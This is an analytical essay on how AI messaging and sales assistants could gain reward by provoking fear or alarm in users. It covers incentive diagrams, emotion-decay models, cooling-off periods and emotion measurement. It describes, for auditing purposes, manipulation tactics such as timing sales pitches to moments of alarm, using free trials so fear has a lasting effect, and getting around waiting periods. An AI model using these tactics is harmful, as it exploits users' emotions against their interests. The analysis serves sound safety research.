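The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emotion distinguishes two standards that people conflate in everyday talk of "warranted" fear. Fear is *fitting* if its object is dangerous, and *warranted* if there is good evidence of danger. A swimmer's fear of a shark beside her is fitting. If the shark is a convincing replica steered by marine biologists, her fear is warranted but not fitting.

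The plain alert causes fear that is both warranted and fitting. The false alert causes fear that is warranted, because people have good reason to believe their bank, but not fitting. An auditor who examined only the customer's reasoning would find no mistake, so the fault must be in the message.

The inflammatory alert also causes fear of a real danger, but the fear may be excessive. The encyclopedia describes someone in a burning house who rightly tries to escape but panics, ignores the firefighter's directions and runs for the nearest door, which leads to the one part of the house with no exit. Similarly, a panicking customer might search for the bank's phone number and call the first result, which could belong to another thief.

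### Emotion as interference with reason

The Stoics held that emotions are false judgments. On their view, someone who fears a tiger wrongly judges that her life matters, when a sage would care only about virtue. This view can't separate the three alerts, because even the plain one would lead the customer to judge, wrongly, that her savings matter.

A milder view treats strong emotion as a threat to clear thinking. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason, and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence holds up when that person examines it. There is evidence that fear can weaken reasoning. Pham's review of experiments, *Emotion and Rationality*, reports that anxious people scan their options haphazardly and tend to choose before considering them all.

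That counts against the inflammatory alert. But the plain and false alerts cause the same anxiety, so anyone who objects only to the false one must be objecting to the lie rather than the fear. The view may also count too much as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation points out that graphic pictures of the harm from smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when viewers learn nothing new from them. We could widen "reason" to include some appeals to emotion, but we would still have to answer the original question of which ones.

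### Emotion as information about value

Pham also describes how emotion helps. People use their feelings about a thing as a quick estimate of its value, and when aroused they rely more on the most informative cues and less on the rest. In *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, Farina describes Tappolet's related philosophical view that emotions are perceptions of our values. On that view, the plain alert helps the customer see what is at stake, while the false alert gives her something like an optical illusion.

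The inflammatory alert is harder to judge because fear is a poor guide to probability. In one experiment that Pham reviews, people would pay much more to avoid a high chance of losing $20 than a low one, but not much more when the risk was an electric shock. A siren might therefore frighten a customer about equally whether the bank is 5% or 95% sure of fraud.

Pham argues that how well feelings guide a choice depends on how closely they correlate with what matters, and so does not call emotion rational or irrational in general. In an experiment, the researcher controls that correlation. An AI system that writes a bank's messages also has some control over it. If the system sends alarming messages only when a thief has broken into a customer's account, her fear is informative. Using the same alarms to sell travel insurance makes her fear less informative, even when there is a real thief.

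### Noggle's ideals for emotion

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) describes belief, desire and emotion as psychological levers, each with an ideal setting. An emotion is at its ideal setting when it rests on true beliefs, suits the situation, and draws attention to things in proportion to their relevance. Noggle defines manipulation as trying to move another person's lever away from the setting that the manipulator thinks is ideal for that person.

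Strong appeals to emotion can be innocent on this account. A speaker who describes starving children vividly is not manipulating his listener if he wants her to give their suffering the weight he thinks it deserves. Noggle gives an example of manipulation in which Jack's partner, Jill, is anxious about layoffs at work. While they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds her of the layoffs so that she will be too anxious to resist him. Her worry may be reasonable, but it is irrelevant to the decision.

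The plain alert is therefore not manipulative. The false alert is manipulative if the sender knows it is false, but not if the bank made an honest mistake. Whether the inflammatory alert is manipulative depends on what its author believes. She is giving customers a kind of advice if she believes they dismiss plain alerts and need a more alarming one to take theft seriously enough, but she is manipulating them if she believes the plain alert frightens them enough and adds the siren to improve her response figures.

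Noggle accepts that this makes manipulation hard to prove. To decide whether Smith manipulates Jones by making him angry, we need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry Smith thinks he already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. Noggle also accepts that a racist who sincerely believes in the danger he describes is not manipulating the people he frightens, though he may be doing something even worse.

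An AI assistant may use the siren only because alerts with sirens earned more, without having any view on how frightened customers should be. Noggle preferred the manipulator's own standard partly because it lets people tell whether they are breaking the rule, but that matters little if the system doesn't check its actions against a rule. Hanna instead asks whether the mental state is objectively faulty. Noggle's later book *Manipulation* defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. An analyst can look for a mistake without knowing what the assistant thinks, but she must still decide how much fear would be a mistake.

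Farina borrows from Klenk an account of manipulation that does not require intent. On this account, manipulation occurs when an injustice gives someone a mental state she would not otherwise have had, and carelessness alone can be the injustice. A bank that never checked its alerts for accuracy could therefore manipulate customers without meaning to frighten them. The account also suggests testing for manipulation by comparing the customer's fear with what she would have felt after a different message.

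### Splitting the factual route from the wording route

To make this comparison in a diagram, the analyst can divide the alert into the facts it states and the tone in which it states them. Fear then has two causes:

- facts stated → belief → fear → freezing the card → reward
- tone → fear → freezing the card → reward

The path test can't separate these routes because it applies to variables, and fear is a variable on both. Instead, the analyst compares the assistant's alert with one that states the same facts in a neutral tone. She attributes the fear customers feel after the neutral version to the facts, and any extra fear to the wording.

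In symbols, let $A_{f,t}$ be a customer's fear after reading facts $f$ in tone $t$, and let $n$ be the neutral tone. Let $U_{f,t}(a)$ be the reward if she reads the facts in tone $t$ but feels fear $a$. The assistant's gain through the wording route is

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{f,t}(A_{f,t})] - \mathbb{E}[U_{f,t}(A_{f,n})].$$

Suppose the plain alert frightens 50 in 100 customers and the inflammatory alert frightens 80. Whatever the tone, 90% of frightened customers freeze their cards, compared with 60% of calm ones. The inflammatory alert then leads 84 in 100 customers to freeze their cards. That number would be 75 if the alert caused only as much fear as the plain one, and 60 if it caused no fear at all. Fear provoked by the wording therefore accounts for nine of the freezes, and fear that comes from the facts accounts for 15.

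The comparison correctly shows that the plain alert gains nothing through the wording route, and it isolates the extra fear that the inflammatory alert causes. But it doesn't reveal the problem with the false alert, whose tone is as neutral as the plain one's. The analyst therefore also has to check the stated facts against the node for whether a break-in occurred.

A gain through the wording route isn't necessarily bad for customers either. In this example, the siren led nine more people in every hundred to protect their money.

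#### Tone as evidence

Tone can be evidence, but the split assumes that it affects fear without affecting belief. Suppose half of all break-ins are serious, and the bank sounds the siren for nine in ten serious cases and one in ten minor ones. A customer who hears it should be 90% sure that her case is serious. Some of the siren's effect then comes from changing her beliefs, and a neutral alert would give her less information.

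Word choice can have the same effect. Pham describes research in France in which newspaper articles about "Mad Cow disease" reduced beef consumption more than comparable articles about "Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease". Pham doubts that the stronger reaction was clearly irrational. The familiar name also links the disease to cattle, so replacing it removes information as well as changing the tone.

The analyst can allow for this by stating the evidence in words, for example by adding "we are 90% sure that this is serious" to the neutral version. But the siren is evidence only while the bank mostly reserves it for serious cases. An assistant that earns a reward for every frozen card may learn to sound it every time. A customer who hears it should then be 50% sure that her case is serious, as she was before. The analyst should therefore judge how much information a tone carries by how the assistant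 actually uses it.

#### Calm wording about real danger

A neutral tone may leave people less worried than they should be. If the bank reports the theft under the heading "Account activity update", many customers will ignore it, and a sharper heading would bring their fear closer to what the facts justify. The comparison would still treat the added fear as provoked by the wording.

There may also be no neutral wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die. A surgeon has to use one description or at least put one first. The encyclopedia disputes some people's conclusion that deliberately choosing between them is therefore not manipulative. It gives the example of a man on a crowded subway car with his rival for a job. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that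 doesn't entitle him to bump his rival out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, a bank has to choose some tone, but that doesn't justify choosing whichever tone earns it the most money.

The customer's state before the alert would be a worse baseline, because all the fear that the plain alert causes would count as provoked. Carroll and colleagues similarly object to treating any significant change in a person as harm. People change without anyone manipulating them, and many changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps someone informed.

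#### True facts chosen to inflame

An assistant that gains nothing from its tone can still gain from its choice of facts. The home-security assistant could calmly list every burglary within two miles over the past ten years and leave out that the burglary rate has halved. Every item would be true, and all the fear would come from the user's beliefs about burglary rather than from the assistant's wording.

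Noggle would count this as manipulation if the sender knew that the list was misleading. On his account, people should attend to beliefs that are true and relevant, and a manipulator can distract them with true but irrelevant facts or leave out relevant ones. The analyst could therefore make a second comparison, keeping the tone the same but adding the missing facts. She would need a standard of relevance, and Noggle admits there is no procedure for deciding what is relevant.

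A person can manipulate someone even with good arguments. In a case by the philosopher Gorin, a man stands to inherit a fortune from someone who believes that life would be meaningless without God. The heir gives the believer rational arguments that God does not exist, hoping the believer will kill himself, and he does. The influence works entirely through reasoned belief, so neither comparison would detect the manipulation.

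### The moving story

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton et al., 2021) defines manipulation without requiring intent. An AI system's communication counts as manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the system, and does so for at least one of three reasons: something bypassed her rational deliberation, she adopted a faulty mental state, or the system would make her worse off for refusing.

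They acknowledge that this may be too broad, since it could include a joke that depends on a brief false belief or a story that plays on emotions. Carroll and colleagues repeat the worry about the story, and separating the two routes doesn't remove it. A writing assistant that learns from readers' ratings may earn higher ratings by making them cry. A flat summary of the same plot would move hardly anyone, so nearly all of the emotion would count as provoked by the wording, even though the readers wanted a moving story.

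Kenton and colleagues suggest that some of these cases might not count if the system makes clear that it is providing entertainment. Otherwise they prefer a definition that is too broad, because they want to know about such behaviour even when it benefits people. A broad definition makes sense for an audit that selects cases for human review, but using it to penalise a system would discourage good fiction.

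Noggle's idea of relevance separates the cases better. A reader's sorrow is relevant to how she rates a sad story. But if the story is about a burglary victim and ends with an offer of a home-security subscription, her sorrow for the fictional victim may affect whether she subscribes, even though it is irrelevant to that decision. Both stories may cause the same amount of sorrow, so the analyst also needs to record which decision the sorrow influences.

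## Why the timing of an emotion matters

A customer who reads the burglary message at noon may be frightened at five past and calm by one o'clock. In the sales example, she decides at once, so her fear has no time to fade. If she decides later, the alarming message may bring the assistant much less reward. The reward therefore depends on when the assistant asks for the sale as well as on how it words the message.

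### How long emotions last

In *Which emotions last longest and why*, Verduyn and Lavrijsen (2014) asked 233 high school students to recall recent emotional episodes and estimate how long each lasted. Each student reported on nine of 27 emotions. Half the students counted an emotion as over when they first stopped feeling it, and the other half when they fully recovered from the event. The median duration was two hours by the first definition and five by the second. Sadness lasted longest, while fear, shame and surprise were among the shortest-lived.

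The study distinguished fear of something present, such as a spider, from anxiety about something in the future, such as a speech, and found that anxiety lasted longer. A sales message that warns about tonight concerns the future, so it may unsettle a customer for longer than the figure for fear suggests. Emotions also tended to last longer if they typically came from important events and if people kept thinking about them.

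The students probably remembered their stronger and longer episodes best, so a sales message may affect people for much less time. *The dynamics of emotions in online interaction* (Garcia, Kappas and colleagues, 2016) reports three studies in which 207 people read or wrote posts for online discussions. Arousal rose when people read emotional posts, whether positive or negative, and then fell back towards its usual level by more than 40% a minute. At that rate, half of the increase is gone in under two minutes. Arousal also dropped after people wrote a post. If typing also calms customers, an assistant may sell more by asking them to buy before it invites them to reply.

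### Modelling the return to a baseline

Kuppens, Oravecz and Tuerlinckx (2010), in *Feelings Change*, propose that each person has an "affective home base", a usual level of pleasantness and arousal. Events push her away from it, and a pull that grows with the distance brings her back. If $\theta$ is her current arousal, $\mu$ her home base and $\kappa$ the strength of the pull, then

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \kappa(\mu - \theta) + \text{noise}.$$

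Two studies tested the model on students who marked on a grid how pleasant and how active they felt. In one, 79 students did this ten times a day for two weeks, and in the other, 60 students did it 50 times a day for four days. In both, the model fitted the ratings much better than a version with no pull towards a baseline.

The pull back to baseline was stronger in the study with more frequent ratings, which suggests that no single rate describes how feelings fade over both minutes and hours. Arousal returned to baseline faster in students who habitually tried to see upsetting events differently. It returned more slowly in students who brooded, but only in the first study.

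For an incentive diagram, it is simpler to let time pass in steps. Vanhasbroeck, Ariens and colleagues, in *Computational models for affect dynamics*, give an overview of models of both kinds. A basic version with steps is

$$a_{t+1} = \rho a_t + \beta m_t + \text{noise}.$$

Here $a_t$ is how far the customer's arousal is above her baseline at step $t$, and $m_t$ is 1 if she reads an alarming message at that step and 0 otherwise. The message raises her arousal by $\beta$, and a fraction $\rho$ of any arousal remains one step later. The *half-life*, the number of steps in which arousal falls by half, is

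$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \rho}.$$

With one-minute steps, a half-life of 20 minutes means that $\rho$ is about 0.966, so arousal falls by about 3.4% a minute.

Applying the formula repeatedly, and leaving out the noise and any arousal she started with, gives her arousal as a sum over all earlier messages:

$$a_t = \beta \sum_{j<t} \rho^{\,t-1-j} m_j.$$

*The goal-relevance of affective stimuli is dynamically represented in affective experience* fits a sum of this kind to people's ratings of valence and arousal as they view a series of images, counting each image as one step.

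The sum shows that an assistant could counteract fading by repeating its message. If it does so after 20 minutes, half the effect of the first message remains, so the customer's arousal rises to 1.5 times its first peak. If it keeps repeating the message every 20 minutes, the peaks approach twice the first one. These figures are probably too high, because they rest on the assumption that the fifth burglary story is as alarming as the first.

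### The sales example with a delay

In the original example, the alarming message gained 17.5 sales per hundred customers through arousal and lost 5 through its pushy text. Suppose now that the assistant asks for the sale $k$ minutes after the message. Assume that 10 in 100 customers are alarmed at any moment for other reasons, and that the message alarms another 70, half of whom calm down every 20 minutes. The effect through arousal is then

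$$0.175 \times 2^{-k/20},$$

while the direct loss stays at 0.05, because the text is just as pushy an hour later. The two are equal when $2^{k/20} = 3.5$, which happens after about 36 minutes. If the assistant asks before then, the alarming message sells more, and if it asks later, the plain one does.

Loewenstein suggests that this is why sellers press for immediate action. They warn that another buyer will snap up the house, or say that the stereo is on sale today only. Self-improvement groups press people to sign up at the introductory meeting.

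#### How much the answer depends on the decay

The break-even delay is always about 1.8 half-lives in this example. With a half-life of two minutes, close to the one in the online discussions, the alarming message would stop being worthwhile after less than four minutes. With a half-life of an hour, it would stay worthwhile for about an hour and 48 minutes. The 20-minute half-life is an assumption, and no experiment has measured how long a message like this one alarms customers.

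The shape of the decay matters too. Wirth, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling intraindividual variability in affect (MIVA)*, report an argument that the usual assumption of exponential decay has no good support. Their own model uses hyperbolic decay, which is fast at first and then much slower. With the same half-life of 20 minutes, the effect through arousal would be

$$\frac{0.175}{1 + k/20},$$

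and the alarming message would keep paying for 50 minutes. The table shows how many more sales per hundred customers it makes than the plain one:

| Delay before asking | Exponential decay | Hyperbolic decay |
|---|---|---|
| None | +12.5 | +12.5 |
| 20 minutes | +3.8 | +3.8 |
| 40 minutes | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| 1 hour | −2.8 | −0.6 |
| 1 day | −5.0 | −4.8 |

Wirth and colleagues don't establish that alarm fades hyperbolically, because they tested their method on simulated data and their model describes pleasantness rather than arousal. They also cite research in which reactions to unpleasant events faded faster than reactions to pleasant ones. If that holds for sales messages, the effect of flattery could fade more slowly than the effect of fear.

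#### An incentive that never quite disappears

When the delay is an hour, the best policy is to send the plain message, which sells 22.5 subscriptions per 100 customers. If those customers also felt the alarm that remains an hour after the other message, 24.7 per 100 would buy. Because the two figures differ, the assistant still has an instrumental control incentive on arousal.

The same is true at every finite delay, because exponential decay never reaches zero. After a day, the leftover alarm would add only about one sale for every 27 billion trillion customers, but that still meets the formal definition.

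The ordinary sales diagram contains the same path, wording → alarm → purchase → reward, whether the assistant asks for the purchase after a minute or after a day. It doesn't show the delay, or that the assistant's best message changes after 36 minutes.

### A diagram with a node for each moment

A *time-sliced diagram* has a separate node for each moment of a variable that changes. For the sales assistant, an analyst could use three moments: immediately after the message, 20 minutes later and an hour later. At each one, the assistant either asks for the sale or waits. The diagram then contains these paths:

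- wording → alarm at once → alarm after 20 minutes → alarm after an hour
- wording → purchase at each moment → reward
- alarm at each moment → purchase at that moment → reward
- alarm at each moment → tone of the customer's replies → asking at that moment
- asking at each moment → purchase at that moment → reward

The time slices must be close enough together to capture the emotion. If the analyst used one slice per day, the customer's alarm would rise and fall between two slices, and the diagram would again show only a direct effect of the wording.

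#### The choice of when to ask

This diagram has four decisions, one about wording and three about asking. To use the single-decision path test on the wording, the analyst has to fix a rule for the other three, which *Agent Incentives* calls "imputing policies". The result depends heavily on the rule she assumes, as these expected sales per hundred customers show:

| When the assistant asks | Plain message | Alarming message |
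|---|---|---|
| At once | 22.5 | 35.0 |
| After 20 minutes | 22.5 | 26.3 |
| After an hour | 22.5 | 19.7 |

An analyst who assumes that the assistant always waits an hour before asking the customer to buy will predict the plain wording. But an assistant that learns wording and timing together will alarm the customer and ask at once, because that combination sells the most. To predict this, the analyst has to treat the two as one decision.

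Suppose instead that she fixes the wording and studies the decision to ask after 20 minutes. The customer's alarm at that point came before the decision, so the assistant can't control it but can still exploit it, as with the mood the customer arrives in. *Agent Incentives* has a separate concept for this, the *value of information*, which a variable has if the agent could earn more by observing it before deciding.

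In the sales example, the value of information is large. After the plain message, 45 in 100 alarmed customers buy. Suppose the assistant could tell when a customer was alarmed and could wait for such a moment to send the plain message. It might wait until she opens a news story about a burglary in her street. It would then sell to 45 in 100 customers without frightening anyone, compared with 35 in 100 using the alarming message. This assumes that every customer becomes alarmed at some point while the assistant can still reach her.

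People use timing this way too. Loewenstein describes lawyers who begin a deposition, the questioning of a witness before trial, with harmless background questions. They save the damaging ones until the witness is tired and more likely to concede something just to finish. The manipulative messages from companion apps also depended on timing, since they arrived just as the user tried to leave.

#### What time slices can't show

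Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in *Agent Incentives* that causal diagrams "struggle to express dynamically changing causal relationships". Time slices solve part of this problem by letting the customer's alarm take different values at different moments. But the relationships between the variables can change as well. Her alarm after 20 minutes affects a purchase at that moment only if the assistant asks her to buy then, and not if it has already made the sale or is waiting.

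The graph covers everything the assistant might do, so it must include the arrow in every case. As with interactions, the functions, not the graph, specify these details, so the analyst needs numbers to find out at which of the three moments alarm matters.

### When the choice outlasts the emotion

So far, alarm has affected only purchases the customer makes while she feels it. An emotion can also influence a choice she makes after it has gone, if she made a related choice while she felt it. Andrade and Ariely (2009) demonstrated this with anger in *The enduring impact of transient emotions on decision making*.

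They used the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The experiment had 110 students and went as follows:

1. The students who would receive the first offer watched a five-minute film clip and wrote about a similar experience of their own. Some saw an arrogant boss fire an employee, who then smashes the firm's architectural models. Others saw part of an episode of the comedy *Friends*.
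2. They received an offer from another student, who could choose only between keeping $7.50 and keeping $2.50. Nearly all of these students (93%) kept $7.50, and the analysis covers the 51 people who received that unfair offer.
3. Everyone spent about 20 minutes on a memory task with neutral pictures.
4. The roles switched, and the students who had received an offer now made one to a different person, with a free choice of how to split the money.
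5. They made one more offer in a *dictator game*, in which the other player has to accept.

The anger was real but brief. Right after the clip, the angry group rated their anger at 5.2 on a nine-point scale, compared with 1.3 in the happy group. After the picture task, the two groups' ratings no longer differed significantly (2.8 and 3.1).

Angry students rejected the unfair offer in 73% of cases, compared with 40% for happy students. When they later made offers themselves, the students who had been angry kept $5.80 on average, compared with $6.50 for those who had been happy. In the dictator game they kept $7.00 compared with $8.00, but this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). Over the three games, students who watched the clip about the boss earned about $2.50 less than those who watched the comedy.

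After switching roles, the students made fairer offers. Lingering anger is unlikely to explain this, since earlier research suggests that angry people are less cooperative. Andrade and Ariely propose that the students looked back at having rejected an unfair offer and concluded that they cared about fairness. The students may instead have expected other people to reject unfair offers as they had, and offered more to be safe. That can't explain the dictator game, where nobody can reject an offer, but the evidence from that game is weak.

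Two paths could connect the film to the later offers:

- film → early anger → first choice → later offers
- film → early anger → late anger → later offers

The results support the first path but not the second. Students' first choices strongly predicted their later offers, and once the analysis accounted for those choices, the film had no significant effect on the offers. A diagram of this experiment therefore needs a node for early anger but may not need one for late anger.

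The evidence for the first path is weaker because the researchers randomised the film but not the first choice. Someone who cares about fairness will reject unfair offers and make fair ones whatever film she has seen, so the two choices could be linked even if the first didn't influence the second. This can't easily explain why the two groups differed, since the films were assigned at random, but it may make the first choice seem more influential than it was. There was also no neutral film, so we can't tell whether anger made people fairer or happiness made them less fair. The whole experiment took place in one session, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts for days.

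Some of the older research that Andrade and Ariely review covers longer periods. In one experiment, people who had signed a petition to keep California beautiful were more likely, two weeks later, to agree to put a large road-safety sign on their lawn. In another, people's mood while they learned about a political candidate still affected their opinion of him a week later. They knew they would have to judge him, so they may have formed an opinion as they learned about him. A third set of experiments supports that explanation. Mood had a lasting effect on people's judgments and choices only if the researchers had asked them for an evaluation while they were still in the mood.

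#### A free trial

A sales assistant could use this by asking for something small while the customer is alarmed. Suppose it offers a free one-week trial, and customers accept it as often as they bought the subscription in the original example: 35 in 100 after the alarming message and 22.5 in 100 after the plain one. A week later, half of those who took the trial subscribe, and so do 10% of the rest. The alarming message then produces 24 subscriptions per 100 customers, and the plain one produces 19.

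The assistant gains five sales per hundred customers from alarm that ended a week earlier. An auditor who measured how customers felt on the day they subscribed would find nothing unusual. The gain may be an overestimate, because it is calculated as if people who accepted the trial in alarm were as likely to subscribe as those who accepted it calmly.

Trials may lead to subscriptions because customers like the product, want to act consistently, or forget to cancel. In each case, the path wording → early alarm → trial → subscription → reward exists, and the delay no longer removes the gain from the alarming message.

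### Cooling-off periods

If strong feelings fade, a law or a shop's own rules could give customers time to calm down. They could make customers wait before buying, or let them buy at once and cancel within a few days. Both are often called cooling-off periods, but they change the diagram differently.

#### Waiting before the purchase

If customers must wait a day before buying, early alarm can affect the sale only through whatever alarm remains the next day. With either type of decay, the alarming message would then sell about five fewer subscriptions per hundred customers than the plain one, so an assistant trained under this rule should learn the plain wording.

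The assistant could get around the one-day wait in two ways. It could send another alarming message just before the wait ends, which would restore the full gain, so the rule would have to block such messages as well as orders during the wait. It could also ask the alarmed customer to reserve a place, start a trial or say how much she likes the product, and rely on her to act consistently with that the next day. To prevent this, the wait would have to come before any commitment, even a free one.

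#### Cancelling afterwards

A right to cancel keeps the arrow from early alarm to purchase and adds a later decision to keep or cancel the subscription. Its effect on the assistant's incentive depends on when the shop gives the reward. If the shop rewards the assistant at the moment of sale, the incentive is unchanged because later cancellations don't affect the reward. The alarming message earns the assistant less if the shop waits and rewards only subscriptions that last past the cancellation period.

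We can work out how many people would have to cancel. The alarming message sells 35 subscriptions per hundred customers, and 17.5 of those depend on the extra alarm. If a share $s$ of these 17.5 buyers cancel and nobody else does, the number of surviving subscriptions is

$$35 - 17.5s.$$

This falls below the plain message's 22.5 only if $s$ exceeds about 0.71. So even with a delayed reward, the assistant would keep using the alarming wording unless more than about seven in ten of the customers it frightened into buying then cancelled.

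#### Whether they would work

None of the experiments described here tested a cooling-off period, and the indirect evidence on cancelling is mixed. Loewenstein's theory implies that a buyer who has calmed down will wonder why she paid so much when she was frightened, which should lead her to cancel. Andrade and Ariely's results, however, suggest that she may take her purchase as a sign that she wanted the product, and keep it.

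The case for waiting before the purchase is somewhat better. In a field study described by Andrade and Ariely, people who had received a small gift at their door were more willing to help a stranger who phoned soon afterwards, but this effect had weakened after 20 minutes. Like them, a customer who waits before choosing anything has no earlier choice to stay consistent with.

A shop could test both rules by randomly assigning each customer a plain or an alarming message, and an immediate sale, a one-day wait or a right to cancel. If the wait works, the alarming message should sell no more than the plain one among customers who have to wait. If the right to cancel works, the alarming message should still sell more at first, but its extra buyers should cancel.

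Waiting also has a drawback when an emotion is warranted. If a bank customer had to wait a day before freezing her stolen card, the thief would have more time to use it. The rule suits a home-security subscription better, since one more day without cover adds little risk in most towns. But a customer whose back door has just been broken by a burglar has a good reason to buy that evening.

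## Measuring emotion well enough to estimate the incentive

To calculate what the sales assistant gains by alarming people, an analyst needs to estimate how much the alarming message raises customers' arousal and how much arousal raises the chance of a purchase. In the invented example, these effects were 70 and 25 percentage points, which gave 17.5 extra sales per hundred customers. With real customers, the analyst can't see who is aroused, so she has to infer it from what they report, how their bodies react or what they write.

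Measurement errors can hide most of the effect. Suppose 10 in 100 customers are aroused after the plain message and 80 after the alarming one, and a sensor classifies both calm and aroused customers correctly 75% of the time. It would classify 30 as aroused after the plain message and 65 after the alarming one, so the difference shrinks from 70 points to 35. Most of the plain-message readers it classifies as aroused are really calm, so the purchase rate in that group is only 5.4 points higher than among the other plain-message readers. Starting from the plain message, the analyst would estimate that arousal gains the assistant 1.9 sales per hundred customers, about a ninth of the true figure. The alarming text, which really loses 5 sales, would appear to gain about 9. She could correct for this if she knew the sensor's error rates, but rates from one group of people may not hold for another.

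### What each measure detects

*egoEMOTION* (2025) compared several sensors while people did real-world tasks. Participants rated their own arousal and valence, and the researchers trained a program to predict from each sensor whether a rating was high or low. The table gives the program's scores for three sensors, where 1 is perfect.

| Measure | What it detects | Speed | Arousal score | Valence score | Tells fear from excitement? |
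|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The feeling a person describes | As long as she takes to answer | – | – | Yes |
| Skin conductance | Sweating | 1 to 3 seconds | 0.76 | 0.64 | No |
| Heart signal | Heart rate and rhythm | Seconds | 0.76 | 0.67 | Poorly |
| Pupil size | Widening of the pupil | About a second | 0.77 | 0.73 | Unreliably |
| Text or voice | Choice of words or tone of voice | Whenever she writes or speaks | – | – | Sometimes |
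| Random guessing | – | – | 0.64 | 0.55 | – |

Self-report has no score because the researchers used it as the standard for judging the sensors. A study like this can't show that a sensor is more accurate than people's own ratings, even if people misjudge their own emotions.

Self-report is also the only measure that directly covers every part of the affective variable. A customer can say that she is angry, how angry she is, and whether she is angry at burglars or at the shop. But she may not notice her feelings or want to admit them, and asking her interrupts the conversation.

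#### Body signals

Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, and the change follows an event quickly. *Affective polarization of space under imminent physical threat*, an experiment with electric shocks, looked for responses within one to three seconds. In *Psychophysiological Response Patterns to Affective Film Stimuli*, unpleasant film clips and pleasant sports clips both raised skin conductance more than neutral clips. *Facial thermal variations* likewise found no difference between pleasant and unpleasant pictures. A terrified customer and a thrilled one could therefore produce the same reading. So could a customer concentrating on a complicated price list, since *Native and non-native language contexts differently modulate mood-driven electrodermal activity* includes attention and mental effort among the things that affect skin conductance.

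Heart rate was more closely related to valence in the film experiment, but it didn't distinguish unpleasant clips from neutral ones. Measuring heart rate outside a laboratory adds another source of error. Sinichi, Gevonden and Krabbendam (2025) considered the validity of wearable heart-rate monitors a critical concern, so they tested four of them on 40 people in *Quality in Question*.

Pupils also react quickly. In *Noradrenaline tracks emotional modulation of attention in human amygdala*, the response to unexpected pictures peaked after about 1.2 seconds, and unpleasant, highly arousing pictures widened the pupils most. But *Emotional valence through pupil* describes inconsistent results on whether pupil size can be used to distinguish pleasant from unpleasant feelings. Pupil size also depends on lighting, screen brightness, caffeine and lack of sleep, according to *Comparing Eye-Tracking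 Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index*. The bank's red alert screen might therefore change the size of a customer's pupils without frightening her.

Combining signals does not solve the problem. *Emotion Recognition from Physiological Signals Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2026) combined heart signals with skin conductance, and its best program identified arousal correctly 53.4% of the time. When the program had to choose among the four combinations of high or low arousal and pleasant or unpleasant feeling, it was right 53.0% of the time. That is better than chance, but the program would often confuse fear with excitement.

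*From Stress to Affect* (2026) reports better results for arousal alone, tested on people whose data was not used in training. One method was right 69% to 79% of the time, depending on the sensors, while a simpler method was right 54% to 56% of the time. The 75% accuracy of the sensor in the example above is therefore realistic. Testing on new people matters because bodies respond differently to emotion. *Emotion Recognition with Minimal Wearable Sensing* (2025) attributes a large drop in performance to these differences.

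#### Text and voice

An online shop has messages from its customers but no sensor readings. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, using 27 emotions and "neutral". Five language models and several other people then labelled the same posts. The researchers scored how closely these labels matched the writer's own on a scale from 0 to 1, penalising both missed and wrongly added emotions. The models scored 0.40 on average. People of the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and people who differed from the writer scored 0.28.

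Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may do better. But no model can reliably detect a feeling that doesn't show in the text, and a frightened customer may type only "ok, sign me up".

The tone of the assistant's message is not a substitute for measuring the user's emotion. In *Persona-E²* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 36 young adults reported how they felt on reading 3,111 news items, social media posts and personal stories. For 82% of the social media posts that a program classified as neutral in tone, readers' most common reaction was negative.

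Voice may reveal more than text. But *Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* (2025) reports that accuracy drops significantly as the number of emotion categories increases, and an analyst needs several categories to separate fear, excitement, anger and guilt.

### Why randomising messages is not enough

Suppose the analyst could measure arousal perfectly and randomly sent each customer one of two messages. Comparing the two groups would show how the wording affects arousal and sales, but not how arousal affects sales, because she did not randomly assign arousal.

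Temperament may influence both emotional arousal and willingness to buy protection. In *Neuroticism Modifies Psychophysiological Responses to Fearful Films*, people who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel distress, had larger skin-conductance responses to frightening films (a correlation of 0.47). Such people might also be more willing to buy protection even when calm.

Differences in temperament could make a message appear to affect sales through arousal when it does not. Suppose half the customers are anxious by temperament, and 40% of them buy whichever message they read, compared with 20% of the others. The alarming message arouses only the anxious customers, and the plain message arouses no one. Sales are 30 per 100 customers after either message, and arousal has no effect on them. But among people who read the alarming message, 40% of aroused customers buy and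 only 20% of calm ones do. An analyst comparing these rates would wrongly conclude that arousal gains the assistant 10 sales per 100 customers and that the message's pushy text loses 10.

#### The missing assumption

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, state what the analyst has to assume. Let $D$ be the message a customer receives and $W$ her traits before she reads it. Let $A(d)$ be her arousal after message $d$, and $U(d', a)$ the reward if she reads message $d'$ with arousal $a$. Randomising the messages ensures that $D$ is unrelated to either of these. The analyst also needs

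$$U(d', a) \perp A(d) \mid D = d,\ W = w,$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". Among customers who read the same message and have the same measured traits, how aroused each one becomes must tell us nothing about how readily she would buy at any given level of arousal.

An experiment that randomises only the messages cannot test this assumption directly. *Mediation Analysis in Online Experiments at Booking.com* (2018) relies on randomisation to guarantee the part of the assumption about messages, and assumes the rest.

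The analyst can make the assumption more plausible by measuring customers' anxiety beforehand and comparing people with similar scores. That doesn't help with variables, such as trust in the shop, that the message changes and that affect both arousal and purchases. As with the estimate of the risk, the analyst can't recover the indirect effect by measuring these variables without further assumptions.

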